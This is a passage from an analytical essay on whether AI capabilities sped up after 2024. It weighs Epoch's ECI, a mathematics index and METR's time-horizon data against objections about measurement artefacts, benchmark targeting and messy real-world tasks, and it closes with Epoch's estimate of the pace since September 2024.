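GPT-4 was so far ahead when it came out that no model beat its ECI score until Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later. Any metric that includes GPT-4 will show little progress for the rest of 2023 and a catch-up in 2024, even if the industry as a whole improved steadily and one company released an exceptional model early. In that case, progress should have slowed once the frontier was back on its old trend, but it had not by the middle of 2026. A single early model can explain the lull and part of the sharp bend, but not two years of faster growth.

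The mathematics index and the ECI also share benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, so the index is more a detailed view of one part of the ECI than independent evidence. METR's tasks are separate and come with human completion times.

The forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration in both the ECI and METR's horizons may come from the same measurement artefact. Benchmark designers choose tests that distinguish the current best models from the ones they expect next, so the tests change along with the models. The ECI can separate a change in the tests from a change in the models only by assuming a shape for the success curve.

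This is a serious objection to reading too much into the ECI's points, but it is weaker for METR's data. METR gives old and new models the same tasks, so a change of tests can't steepen the trend partway through the series. An artefact would have to come from the tasks themselves, and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain fast growth after horizons had passed 30 minutes.

The three metrics more likely agree because companies improved their models most at the kind of work all three measure. Epoch notes that the metrics are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. That makes both areas natural targets for reinforcement learning, and companies have said they want to improve in them. Epoch therefore cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

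*How to game the METR plot* makes the same point more strongly, arguing that the plot measures exactly what the companies are focusing on. It also notes that only 14 tasks fell in the length range that mattered for the best models of late 2025, so a company that trained on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems could raise its horizon considerably by solving one or two more of those tasks.

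Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that models improved on messy tasks as well as tidy ones. They rated METR's tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear instructions, irreversible mistakes and changing conditions. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But on tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half. The test is limited because a computer scored every task and none had more than 8 of the 16 features, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. They also compared only the gain over the whole period, so the result doesn't show whether progress on messy tasks sped up in 2024.

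The three metrics are good evidence that AI models began improving faster in 2024 at programming, mathematics and similar work. They are much weaker evidence about capabilities in general, and a fourth metric that agreed with them for the same reason would add little. Testing whether capabilities in general sped up would take benchmarks that cover several years, include many models from before 2024, and involve judgement that a program can't check. Few benchmarks do all three, and Epoch says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of tests that span enough releases.

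### The pace since September 2024

Using ECI data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. It fitted this line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and the 6-point line to 10 non-reasoning ones. Unlike Epoch's earlier analyses, this one used no models from before 2023. Epoch roughly equates 5 points with one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's own figure for the period since 2023.

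The 13 records show no sign of a further speed-up. The index rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If growth in ECI points were still accelerating as the quadratic implies, the second rate should have been about 2.5 points a year higher than the first. Scores are uncertain by several points, so the data can't rule out a mild acceleration.

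No model in the September data had beaten Claude Fable 5. By mid-August the record was two points below Epoch's line. That gap is less than two months of progress at the current pace, and the record was well inside the prediction interval. Epoch's line reaches about 170 points at the end of 2026, and the 90% interval for a model that sets a record then is 166 to 176.
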